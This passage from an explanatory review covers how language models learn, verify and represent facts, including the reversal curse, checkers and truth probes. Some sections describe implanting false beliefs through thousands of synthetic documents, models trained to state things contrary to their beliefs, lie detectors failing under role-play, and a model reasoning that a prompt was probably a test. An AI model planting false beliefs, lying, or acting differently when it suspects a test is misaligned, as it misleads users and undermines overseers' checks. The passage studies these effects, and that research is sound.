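The method avoids the reversal curse by adding the reversed sentence to the training data, but it doesn't make the network any better at reversing facts. This limits the method, because every fact has a great many consequences and Akyürek and colleagues generated only the immediate ones. When they added 10 new facts, the model correctly answered 30% of the questions that depended on them, compared with 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 new facts, it answered only 15.4%, compared with 4.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

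Shi's results point to the same limitation. One of the methods in that comparison, CaKE, has another language model write practice questions about each new fact. CaKE did better than plain fine-tuning only on questions whose answers were already in the practice text.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a more resource-intensive approach. A language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a false statement for granted, and developers train a second model on them as if they were ordinary pre-training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens, for each false claim, such as bad advice on baking cakes or an invented result of a Kansas vote on abortion. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated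 text, made the traces of this training in the model's activations fainter but also weakened the implanted belief.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested whether an implanted fact affects a model's answers to questions several logical steps away, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether the model still believes the fact when challenged. Training on synthetic documents often produced beliefs that passed these tests when prompting and direct edits to the parameters did not, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. Stating the fact directly and consistently mattered more than making the documents realistic. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models maintained facts implanted with 10,000 documents under persistent objections better than facts supplied through the prompt, even after being trained specifically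 to accept facts in the prompt.

These results look much better than the 30% that Shi found after ordinary fine-tuning, but they may not show that the models infer more on their own. The model that writes the training documents has the claim in its prompt, so it can work out many consequences and include them. A model trained on 40,000 such documents may have learned the consequences directly from them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing a particular consequence from all the documents and then asking the trained model about it. Even if a model gets many consequences of a new fact right, the new fact may not have replaced the old one, because the model can go on confirming both.

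### Back to Carla's grandmother

In the family example from the beginning, the two documents state that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father, so both put the parent first. Naming Carla's grandmother means starting with the child and following both facts backwards. Judging by the reversal experiments, a model that had only ever seen these facts in this order would fail even with written reasoning, because it couldn't get from Carla to Ben. It might still find Ana by listing possible grandmothers and following each one's descendants forwards. "Who is Ana's grandchild?" would be much easier to answer, since the model could follow both facts in the order it learned them.

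The table applies the experiments to this family. It is a set of predictions, based mostly on models that are now old or small.

| How the model met the two facts | Immediate answer | Answer with written steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are in the prompt | Often right, unless other facts distract it | Usually right |
| Separate documents, in the order the question needs, and one fact is familiar from pre-training | Sometimes right | Usually right |
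| Separate documents, in the order the question needs, and both facts are new | About chance | Usually right |
| Separate documents, in the opposite order only | About chance | Wrong, unless it can search among known names |

For a famous family, the relations appear many times in ordinary text, in both directions, and the grandmother's name probably does too. The failures should be most common for facts that appear once or twice in a single form, and people are also unlikely to have written down the consequences of those facts.

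## Recognising and producing a fact: models as checkers of their own answers

A model that can't name Carla's grandmother may still answer "yes" when asked whether she is Ana. Similarly, people often can't recall a name that they would recognise in a list. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges proposed ones. If a model judges better than it produces, it might filter its own output, and a new statement that passed the filter would be more trustworthy than an unfiltered sample.

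Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, followed this gap through the life of a fact, from the first training sentences to a later update. Their measure of generation, G, is the average probability that a model gives the right answer to an open question. Their measure of verification is

V = (1 − α)A + αR,

where A is the probability that the model accepts a right answer, R is the probability that it rejects a wrong one, and α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. In their experiments α is 0.5, so a model that tosses a coin scores 0.5 for verification, as does one that always says "yes". A model that guesses in reply to an open question usually scores close to zero. Davidson and colleagues therefore define a corrected score as well, V − max(α, 1 − α), which subtracts what a model could earn by always giving the same reply.

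### Learning, forgetting and updating invented facts

The researchers used language models to invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. These were a small and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training text contained no questions.

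All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. Partway through training, a model could judge proposed answers with accuracy well above chance while producing almost no right ones. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed for the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so developers couldn't have detected the gap by watching the loss.

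However, the verification questions were fairly easy. The false statements paired an invented name with a real one, as in the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could do well by detecting that two invented names had appeared together, without representing that one cures the other. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases so that the correct answer would be clear, but swapping the cures of two invented diseases would have been a harder test.

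The models then trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off. Larger models, and models that had trained on the invented facts for longer, retained more of their ability to verify them.

In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every paraphrase with a new answer and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify the two answers, they confirmed both, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The new text included no statement that the old answer was wrong, so the training did not penalise the models for accepting it.

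A model that confirms both answers fails the coherence test if only one can be right. But a disease can have two cures, and a model that has read about both may reasonably accept both. The failure is clearer for questions with a single answer, such as who holds an office on a given day.

### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models learn, so they chose three kinds of fact that people write about to very different extents: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. To make false versions, they changed an index value by up to 2%, a game score by up to ten points, or two of the five main lottery numbers.

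The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They verified better-covered facts more reliably than they produced them, and did both well for recent index values. The table averages the three subjects. For comparison, its last column gives (1 + G)/2, the score a model would get if it recalled as many facts as the tested model, judged those perfectly, and guessed at random on the rest.

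| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false one | Verification score | Recall plus coin tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
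| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

On these averages, no model verifies answers noticeably better than would be expected from recall and guessing. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap between verifying and producing answers is wider in smaller models, but they don't apply their own correction for guessing to that comparison. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest uncorrected gap, 39 points, even though it produced no correct answers and its verification accuracy was below chance.

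The averages hide a real advantage of verification over recall for facts with moderate coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. Its verification score was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% expected from using recall where it succeeds and tossing a coin otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these games and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in about 70% of cases and only Bob's in 2.4%. It accepts both in about 10%, which is another failure of coherence, since a game has only one final score.

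More reasoning barely changed how often the models produced the right answer. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted more true statements (90%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%). The mini version's rejection rate for false statements fell from 54% to 43%. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning was about the test instead of the fact. One reply about a lottery draw treated the numbers as real, on the grounds that such prompts often come from accurate records. Another described them as probably invented to test the model.

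Davidson and colleagues looked for the multi-verse state in these models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had really held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. The odds of a model rejecting the claim were roughly 40% lower than for a random top-ten song, and the effect was strongest for adjacent weeks. The models may be confusing dates more than retaining outdated facts. GPT 5.4 made the mistake more often with songs from earlier weeks, as the multi-verse explanation predicts, but Gemini 3 Flash made it about equally often with songs from earlier and later weeks.

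### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and its checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 44 accepted answers, 32 are right, or about 73%. In general, if p is the share of answers that are right, and a and b are the checker's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then

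share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The same checker is of little use when right answers are rare. If only 1 proposal in 1,000 is right, then out of 100,000 proposals the checker accepts 80 right ones and 19,980 wrong ones, so only about 0.4% of the accepted proposals are right. Generating more proposals doesn't change this percentage.

Each acceptance by the checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, which is 4 here. If the odds start at 1 to 999, an answer must pass five checks in a row to be more likely right than wrong, because 4⁵ is 1,024. Only about a third of right answers would pass all five. A sound checker, such as the proof-checking software used in mathematics, has b = 0, so everything it accepts is right, however rare right answers are.

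The calculation with five checks also assumes that each check makes its mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the same model does all of them. When a generator and a checker have learned the same falsehood, the generator produces it often and the checker accepts it every time. Suppose that, for this reason, the checker in the first example accepts 36 of the 60 wrong answers instead of 12. Only 47% of the accepted answers are then right, and repeating the same judgement doesn't help. If the checker accepted 48 of the 60, filtering would leave the share of right answers unchanged at 40%.

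Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the term "verifier gain" for the improvement from filtering. This gain is 33 percentage points in the first example and 7 in the one with shared mistakes. They studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked them. Models also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

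The advantage of a different family partly reflects how much room a model has to improve. A model that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any filter, while a weaker model could gain more. But this ceiling doesn't explain why stronger models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

A checker from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false index value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Part of this excess probably arose because certain false values were very close to the true ones.

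### The dispute over self-checking in 2023

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such conflicts were. In some tasks, the model was asked for both a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, so that it couldn't score well by approving everything. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent with its answers about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Consistency ranged from 95% on factual questions to near chance on some less familiar tasks.

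They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, only on cases where its answer and its verdict agreed. Agreement rose from 60% to 93%, and the answers and verdicts also became more accurate. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a model can give a wrong answer and then judge it correct.

A consistent model needn't give an answer the same probability when generating it as when checking it, however. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a generator must divide its probability among all the right answers, while a checker can fully accept each one. The sign of conflict in the coherence test is therefore a positive generation probability for an answer that the checker firmly rejects, not a low one for a right answer.

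In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that models produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to do so. In 10 of 13 language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing acceptable answers but worse at choosing the right one from a list. When choosing summaries of news articles, GPT-4 was right every time if the wrong options were far off the subject, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. It also wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then said they had sketched only one design.

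These results are compatible with models being better at verifying answers than at producing them. West and colleagues compared models with people who write equally well, so their hypothesis can hold even if a model's raw score is higher for judging than for writing.

Several earlier studies had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to software that compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with this check, but fell to 89.0% after two rounds of review without it. Without the check, the model could change right answers to wrong ones, and because most of its first answers were right, it had far more chances to introduce errors than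 to fix them.

Huang and colleagues also tested debates between copies of GPT-3.5. A majority vote among nine separate answers was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a debate that used nine responses. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

### Recall, computation and taste

Picking one birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits of information, while a yes-or-no judgement of a proposed date takes at most one. A partial memory can therefore be enough to judge an answer. Suppose a model has retained only that Zoe was born in autumn. It can confidently reject 7 March, but it will name her actual birthday, 2 October, only about once in 91 attempts.

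The same model can't filter its own answers, because all its guesses fall in autumn and agree with everything it remembers. Judging whether a guess is right takes the same missing knowledge as producing the answer. This may explain how Davidson and colleagues could find that models verify facts they can't produce, while Lu and colleagues found little benefit from filtering on questions that depend on recall. An earlier study found no gap between producing and verifying answers to factual questions, but Davidson and colleagues attribute that to the model having already learned those facts well.

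Computation is different because a checker can use a method that the generator didn't. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that any checker can in principle be turned into a generator by proposing candidates until one passes, so the difference lies in how much computation the search takes. Nobody has proved whether an efficient method can always replace that search, which is the P versus NP question.

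*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof in similar terms. A generator has to find a chain of valid steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, while a checker only has to follow a given chain. But the checker still has to judge every step correctly, because a single unnoticed error can make the whole proof invalid.

An easier way to check an answer helps a model only if the model uses it instead of recomputing the answer. There is a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. One can test whether AB = C by multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers x and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. This takes much less work than recomputing the product and rarely misses an error if repeated a few times.

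A reader can recognise a good poem without being able to write one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that generation is especially hard in creative work because the result must be both good and unlike existing work. But a writer can choose any of a huge number of acceptable continuations and stay with familiar ones, while a judge has no exact standard and must assess whatever alternatives it receives, including subtly bad ones. The theory of generation in the limit contains an idealised version of the writer's advantage, since a learner can generate valid strings from examples that aren't enough to detect another generator's errors.

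### Self-correction in models trained to reason

Newer models write long chains of reasoning that often include remarks such as "let me check". Lu and colleagues found such phrases in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. The researchers suggest that a separate self-check adds little for the newer models because these models have already checked their work while solving the problem.

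Much of this checking leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and for most models under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The extra text made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

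The 90% figure makes the checking look worse than it is, because even a perfect checker would confirm every right answer. If 70% of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 3 points means that later checking corrected a net 10% of the wrong ones. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after the first complete answer, so their figures leave out any errors the model caught before that.

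Other studies also find that late correction rarely works. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five fixes were to formatting. In *EDGE-GRPO* (2025), most of the models reached the right answer less than 5% of the time when the researchers made them reconsider a wrong one. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed very few errors from long reasoning, and that models reflected less often and less thoroughly in later attempts at a problem than in the first.

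Models are better at correcting errors that aren't their own. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted artificial mistakes into models' reasoning and found that many models corrected them, including some without special training in long reasoning. An inserted mistake is probably easier to catch because it conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written, while a mistake the model makes itself may be its most probable continuation. A mistake caused by an unlucky random draw is an intermediate case, since the model produced it but may give a better continuation a higher probability.

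That fits the finding in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) that models can recover from an error when they are already able to produce a successful continuation.

#### Training a model to find its own faults

Models can learn to check their own answers better. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) states that even advanced reasoning models often struggled to judge their own solutions without a known answer. Training the LongCat model to verify its solutions as well as produce them sped up learning and improved the solutions.

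The most detailed evidence comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. At first, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained checker easily found flaws. The researchers trained the checker on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Because a checker could give a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that did not exist, they trained another model to assess whether the reported flaws were real.

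They then rewarded the proof writer for both its proof and its assessment of the proof:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-analysis).

A model that submits a worthless proof scores 0 if it rates the proof as perfect and 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it submits.

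After this training, repeated rounds of self-checking and revision substantially improved the model's proofs, and the ones it rated highest were better than average. The researchers measured these gains with their own checker, so errors it missed could have inflated them. Human experts graded a separate set of competition results, for which the model generated and checked many proofs in parallel. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

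The trained model therefore passes the correction test on many proofs without outside feedback when answering, although it needed a great deal of it during training. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically found the real faults in its proofs but failed to repair them. It could still avoid a false claim by reporting that the proof was incomplete.

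## Reading truth judgements from a model's activations

In the experiments on self-checking, models gave their verdicts in words. A model's activations could also contain a judgement of truth that appears in neither its answers nor its stated verdicts. To find one, researchers have to define what it means for a model to know an answer it doesn't give. They also have to show that the signal tracks truth itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

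### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by comparison. Let A be the set of right answers to a question and B a set of plausible wrong ones, and let S be any method that uses the model to score an answer. The model's knowledge, relative to S, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (|A| · |B|),

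where a is in A and b is in B. If K is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one. An external method uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

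The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and used another language model to mark them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. To judge an answer from the model's activations, they applied a linear probe to the activations for the question followed by the proposed answer.

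The table shows Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
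| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. A random ranking would do this once in 15 tries, so a single example is weak evidence, but K was higher with the probe for every model and every type of question. On average it was 40% higher than with the best external method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

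For 9% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, yet the probe ranked the right answer first once the researchers added it. A generator that samples and then filters would almost never have the right answer to those questions among its samples. Greedy decoding was 21.2% accurate, and using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7%. Adding the right answers that sampling had missed raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing them.

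The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on labelled answers to other questions and gave the external methods no such training. But the probe can't just be reproducing the output probabilities. Its examples of right answers came from the model's greedy decoding, so a probe that had only learned to favour probable answers would have given low ranks to answers that the model never sampled.

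Ranking answers is also easier than checking whether each one is true. In the table, the probe gives its top-ranked answer a probability of 0.465, so a checker that accepted only answers above 0.5 would reject all six. These results pass the encoding test, but they don't show that the model uses the information. If the model's answers had depended strongly on this information, it would not have been hidden. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't test coherence between related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also represents Paris as a city in France.

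### Training a probe for truth

Gekhman and colleagues' probe compares answers to the same question. Other researchers have looked for a signal that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. They usually feed a model statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and train a probe on the activations at the end of each.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an especially simple version. They averaged the activations for true statements (μ⁺) and for false ones (μ⁻) and took the difference,

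θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

as the direction of truth. A new statement counts as true if its activation points far enough along θ. They report that such probes, trained on one kind of statement, work on others in the LLaMA-2 models, and that interventions can make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa.

Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might represent whether a statement is true. They gave it a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt all shifted the answer towards "TRUE". The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt represent the reply. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations at the end of the statement store whether it is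 true.

The probe might instead detect probable text. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated with the probability of the text at 0.85. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. To separate the two explanations, Marks and Tegmark included negated statements and text that states no facts but has a likely or unlikely ending.

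It is also possible to train a probe without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes many such pairs and trains a probe to output a probability p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for its negation that minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

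The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The second term pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, so they don't measure the model's confidence. Its penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01.

A network may learn to encode truth because doing so helps it predict ordinary text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. In such data, whether the earlier statements are true helps predict the later ones. The transformer first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions. The researchers found a similar pattern in pre-trained language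 models.

### What else a probe might detect

Before proposing accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as conditions for belief, Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained labelled probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

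They then added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. A probe that scores below chance detects a real property, but one that doesn't reverse when "not" reverses the truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest close association as one such property, since "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

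The unlabelled method failed more completely. Its probes satisfied the training objective almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The minimum is 50%, because one can swap the labels "true" and "false" if a probe does worse. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. The probe had learned to detect "not", which is enough to produce opposite outputs for the two sentences in each pair, as the objective requires.

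Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by normalising the activations for each half of the pairs separately, to remove the grammatical difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even when this works, the method finds the most prominent remaining difference, which may not be knowledge.

No improvement in normalisation can answer Levinstein and Herrmann's logical objection. For any statement x and any property P,

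Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

So a probe for "true and commonly believed" satisfies the first term of the objective just as well as a probe for "true". Labels don't fully solve this, because settled facts also tend to be commonly believed. This seriously limits the use of probes for checking unsettled claims.

They add that even accurate readings may not be the model's beliefs. Suppose a man's uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise. The man can forecast accurately by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those reversed forecasts or invest according to them. A probe can likewise extract a correct verdict from activations that the model uses for something else.

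### New topics, negations and inferences

Later studies are more favourable on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenged Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, suggesting that a probe's success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the truth directions examined in that paper transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

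Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated sentences, the probes in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

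Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last layers, so probing early layers can't explain their result. They used an older model and more varied statements, either of which might explain it.

Poulis and colleagues also used statements whose truth a model has to work out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probably no training document contains this sentence, but it follows from facts about the five cities. The table shows how well probes transferred to harder statements and between subjects.

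| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting among five cities | The same kind of statement | 0.82 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |
| Sums with one operation | City facts, negations and conjunctions | 0.96 |

The last row shows surprisingly good transfer. A probe trained only on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 could classify claims about cities as true or false, which suggests that the two subjects share a signal. When the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct, this transfer became perfect, and a probe trained on sums with two operations also reached 0.96 on the city statements. Adding the question didn't fix the failures on harder statements.

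The failures matter more for generating new facts, because the probes are weakest on claims that take several steps to derive, and training documents are least likely to have stated those claims. However, Poulis and colleagues didn't ask the models for their own answers, and none of the models they tested was a reasoning model. A model may not have finished counting by the end of the sentence, in which case a probe would find no clear truth judgement in its activations. The signal might be much stronger if the model wrote out the count first.

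*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes and failures. It reports that a model can have a general truth direction alongside separate directions for particular kinds of truth. The general direction was useful for detection, but changing the specific ones had more effect on what the model wrote. This may be because the general direction is a mixture of the specific ones, and only the specific ones influence the outputs. If so, the general direction would pass the encoding test and partly pass the coherence test, while the specific directions would pass the test of use.

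### Personas and hidden beliefs

Models also state falsehoods because of the role they are playing, so role-play can help test whether a probe detects truth or whatever the current text treats as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes this way, using 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers followed the same persona prompt. A probe may do well elsewhere by recognising that the prompt calls for falsehoods, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

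*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests lie detectors based on a model's activations or output probabilities. These detectors worked on 31 open models prompted to lie, and worked better on the more capable ones. All of them were much less accurate on a harder case, 13 models trained so that their statements contradict their beliefs. Cooney confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. A language model that read this reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, though partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that were readable there. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

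These are tests of lying, where the model has the truth available but writes something else. When a model invents a birthday, the network may not contain the correct date, so even a perfect lie detector could miss many hallucinations.

### Predicting a contradiction before it appears

An early method looked for particular facts about particular people and things instead of a general signal of truth. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, called it REMEDI and tested it mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To make the model treat London Bridge as being in Arizona, they replaced the activation h at the bridge's name with

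z = h + Wa + b,

where a is the model's average activation for the words "is located in Arizona", and W and b are learned from other examples so that the model continues accordingly. After such edits, the model rated the new fact above the old one 98% of the time. Stating the new fact in the prompt achieved this only 80% of the time.

The same vectors can predict errors. Suppose the prompt says that London Bridge is in Arizona and then asks how to reach it. If d is the vector Wa + b for a given location, REMEDI predicts that GPT-J will ignore the prompt when

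h · d(London) > h · d(Arizona),

that is, when the activation at the bridge's name matches London better than Arizona. For facts from pre-training, it compares the true fact with a false alternative in the same way.

The predictions were better than chance but poor. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction, they scored 0.26 for facts from pre-training and 0.24 for facts in the prompt. A classifier trained directly on examples of the model's errors scored 0.93 on both. The activations therefore contained strong signs of a coming error, but REMEDI detected only a small part of them. Hernandez and colleagues also report F1 scores, but these are unreliable here because a network with random parameters scored higher than the trained GPT-J.

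REMEDI's edits changed the outputs reliably but its readings were weak, so it passes the test of use much more convincingly than the encoding test. It can also correct an answer before the model writes it. When a prompt described someone's work without naming the job, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first 55% of the time. This rose to 71% when the researchers used REMEDI to add the description to the activation at the person's name. The edit added only what was already in the prompt, so GPT-J had been failing to use that information. GPT-J didn't detect or correct this failure itself; the researchers applied the edit from outside.

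### Familiar names

A classifier can predict an error without identifying the false claim, for example by detecting that the model has no information about the subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Some were active when the model recognised an athlete or film as one it could recall facts about, and others were active when it didn't.

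Changing these signals could make the model decline questions about people and things it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined. The autoencoders came from the base model, before any chat training, yet the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. They also found that the directions disrupt the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

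The signal passes the tests of encoding and use, but it encodes whether the name is familiar, not whether what the model writes about that name is true. If Ana and Dora are both familiar names, the signal can't indicate which of them is Carla's grandmother. It is more useful for Zoe's birthday, since an unfamiliar name is a good reason to answer "I don't know". But if Zoe were a famous singer whose birthday had never appeared in the training data, her name would be familiar and the model might well make up a date. The second intervention shows this danger, because it made the model more likely to answer without giving it any new facts.

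Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question for a similar reason. A probe that labels single answers as right or wrong might succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty, which doesn't reveal the right answer. The candidate answers for who makes the Volvo B58 all follow the same question, so the model's familiarity with that question can't explain their ranking.

If models such as Gemini 4 Carbon abstain mainly because a name is unfamiliar, they will avoid many hallucinations about obscure people but still make confident errors about well-known ones.

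### Contents a model can report and reason with

Some information in a model's activations seems to be available for many purposes, and some for only one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe, control and reason with only part of what goes on in their brains. According to global workspace theory, that part is the information the brain makes available to many separate processes at once.

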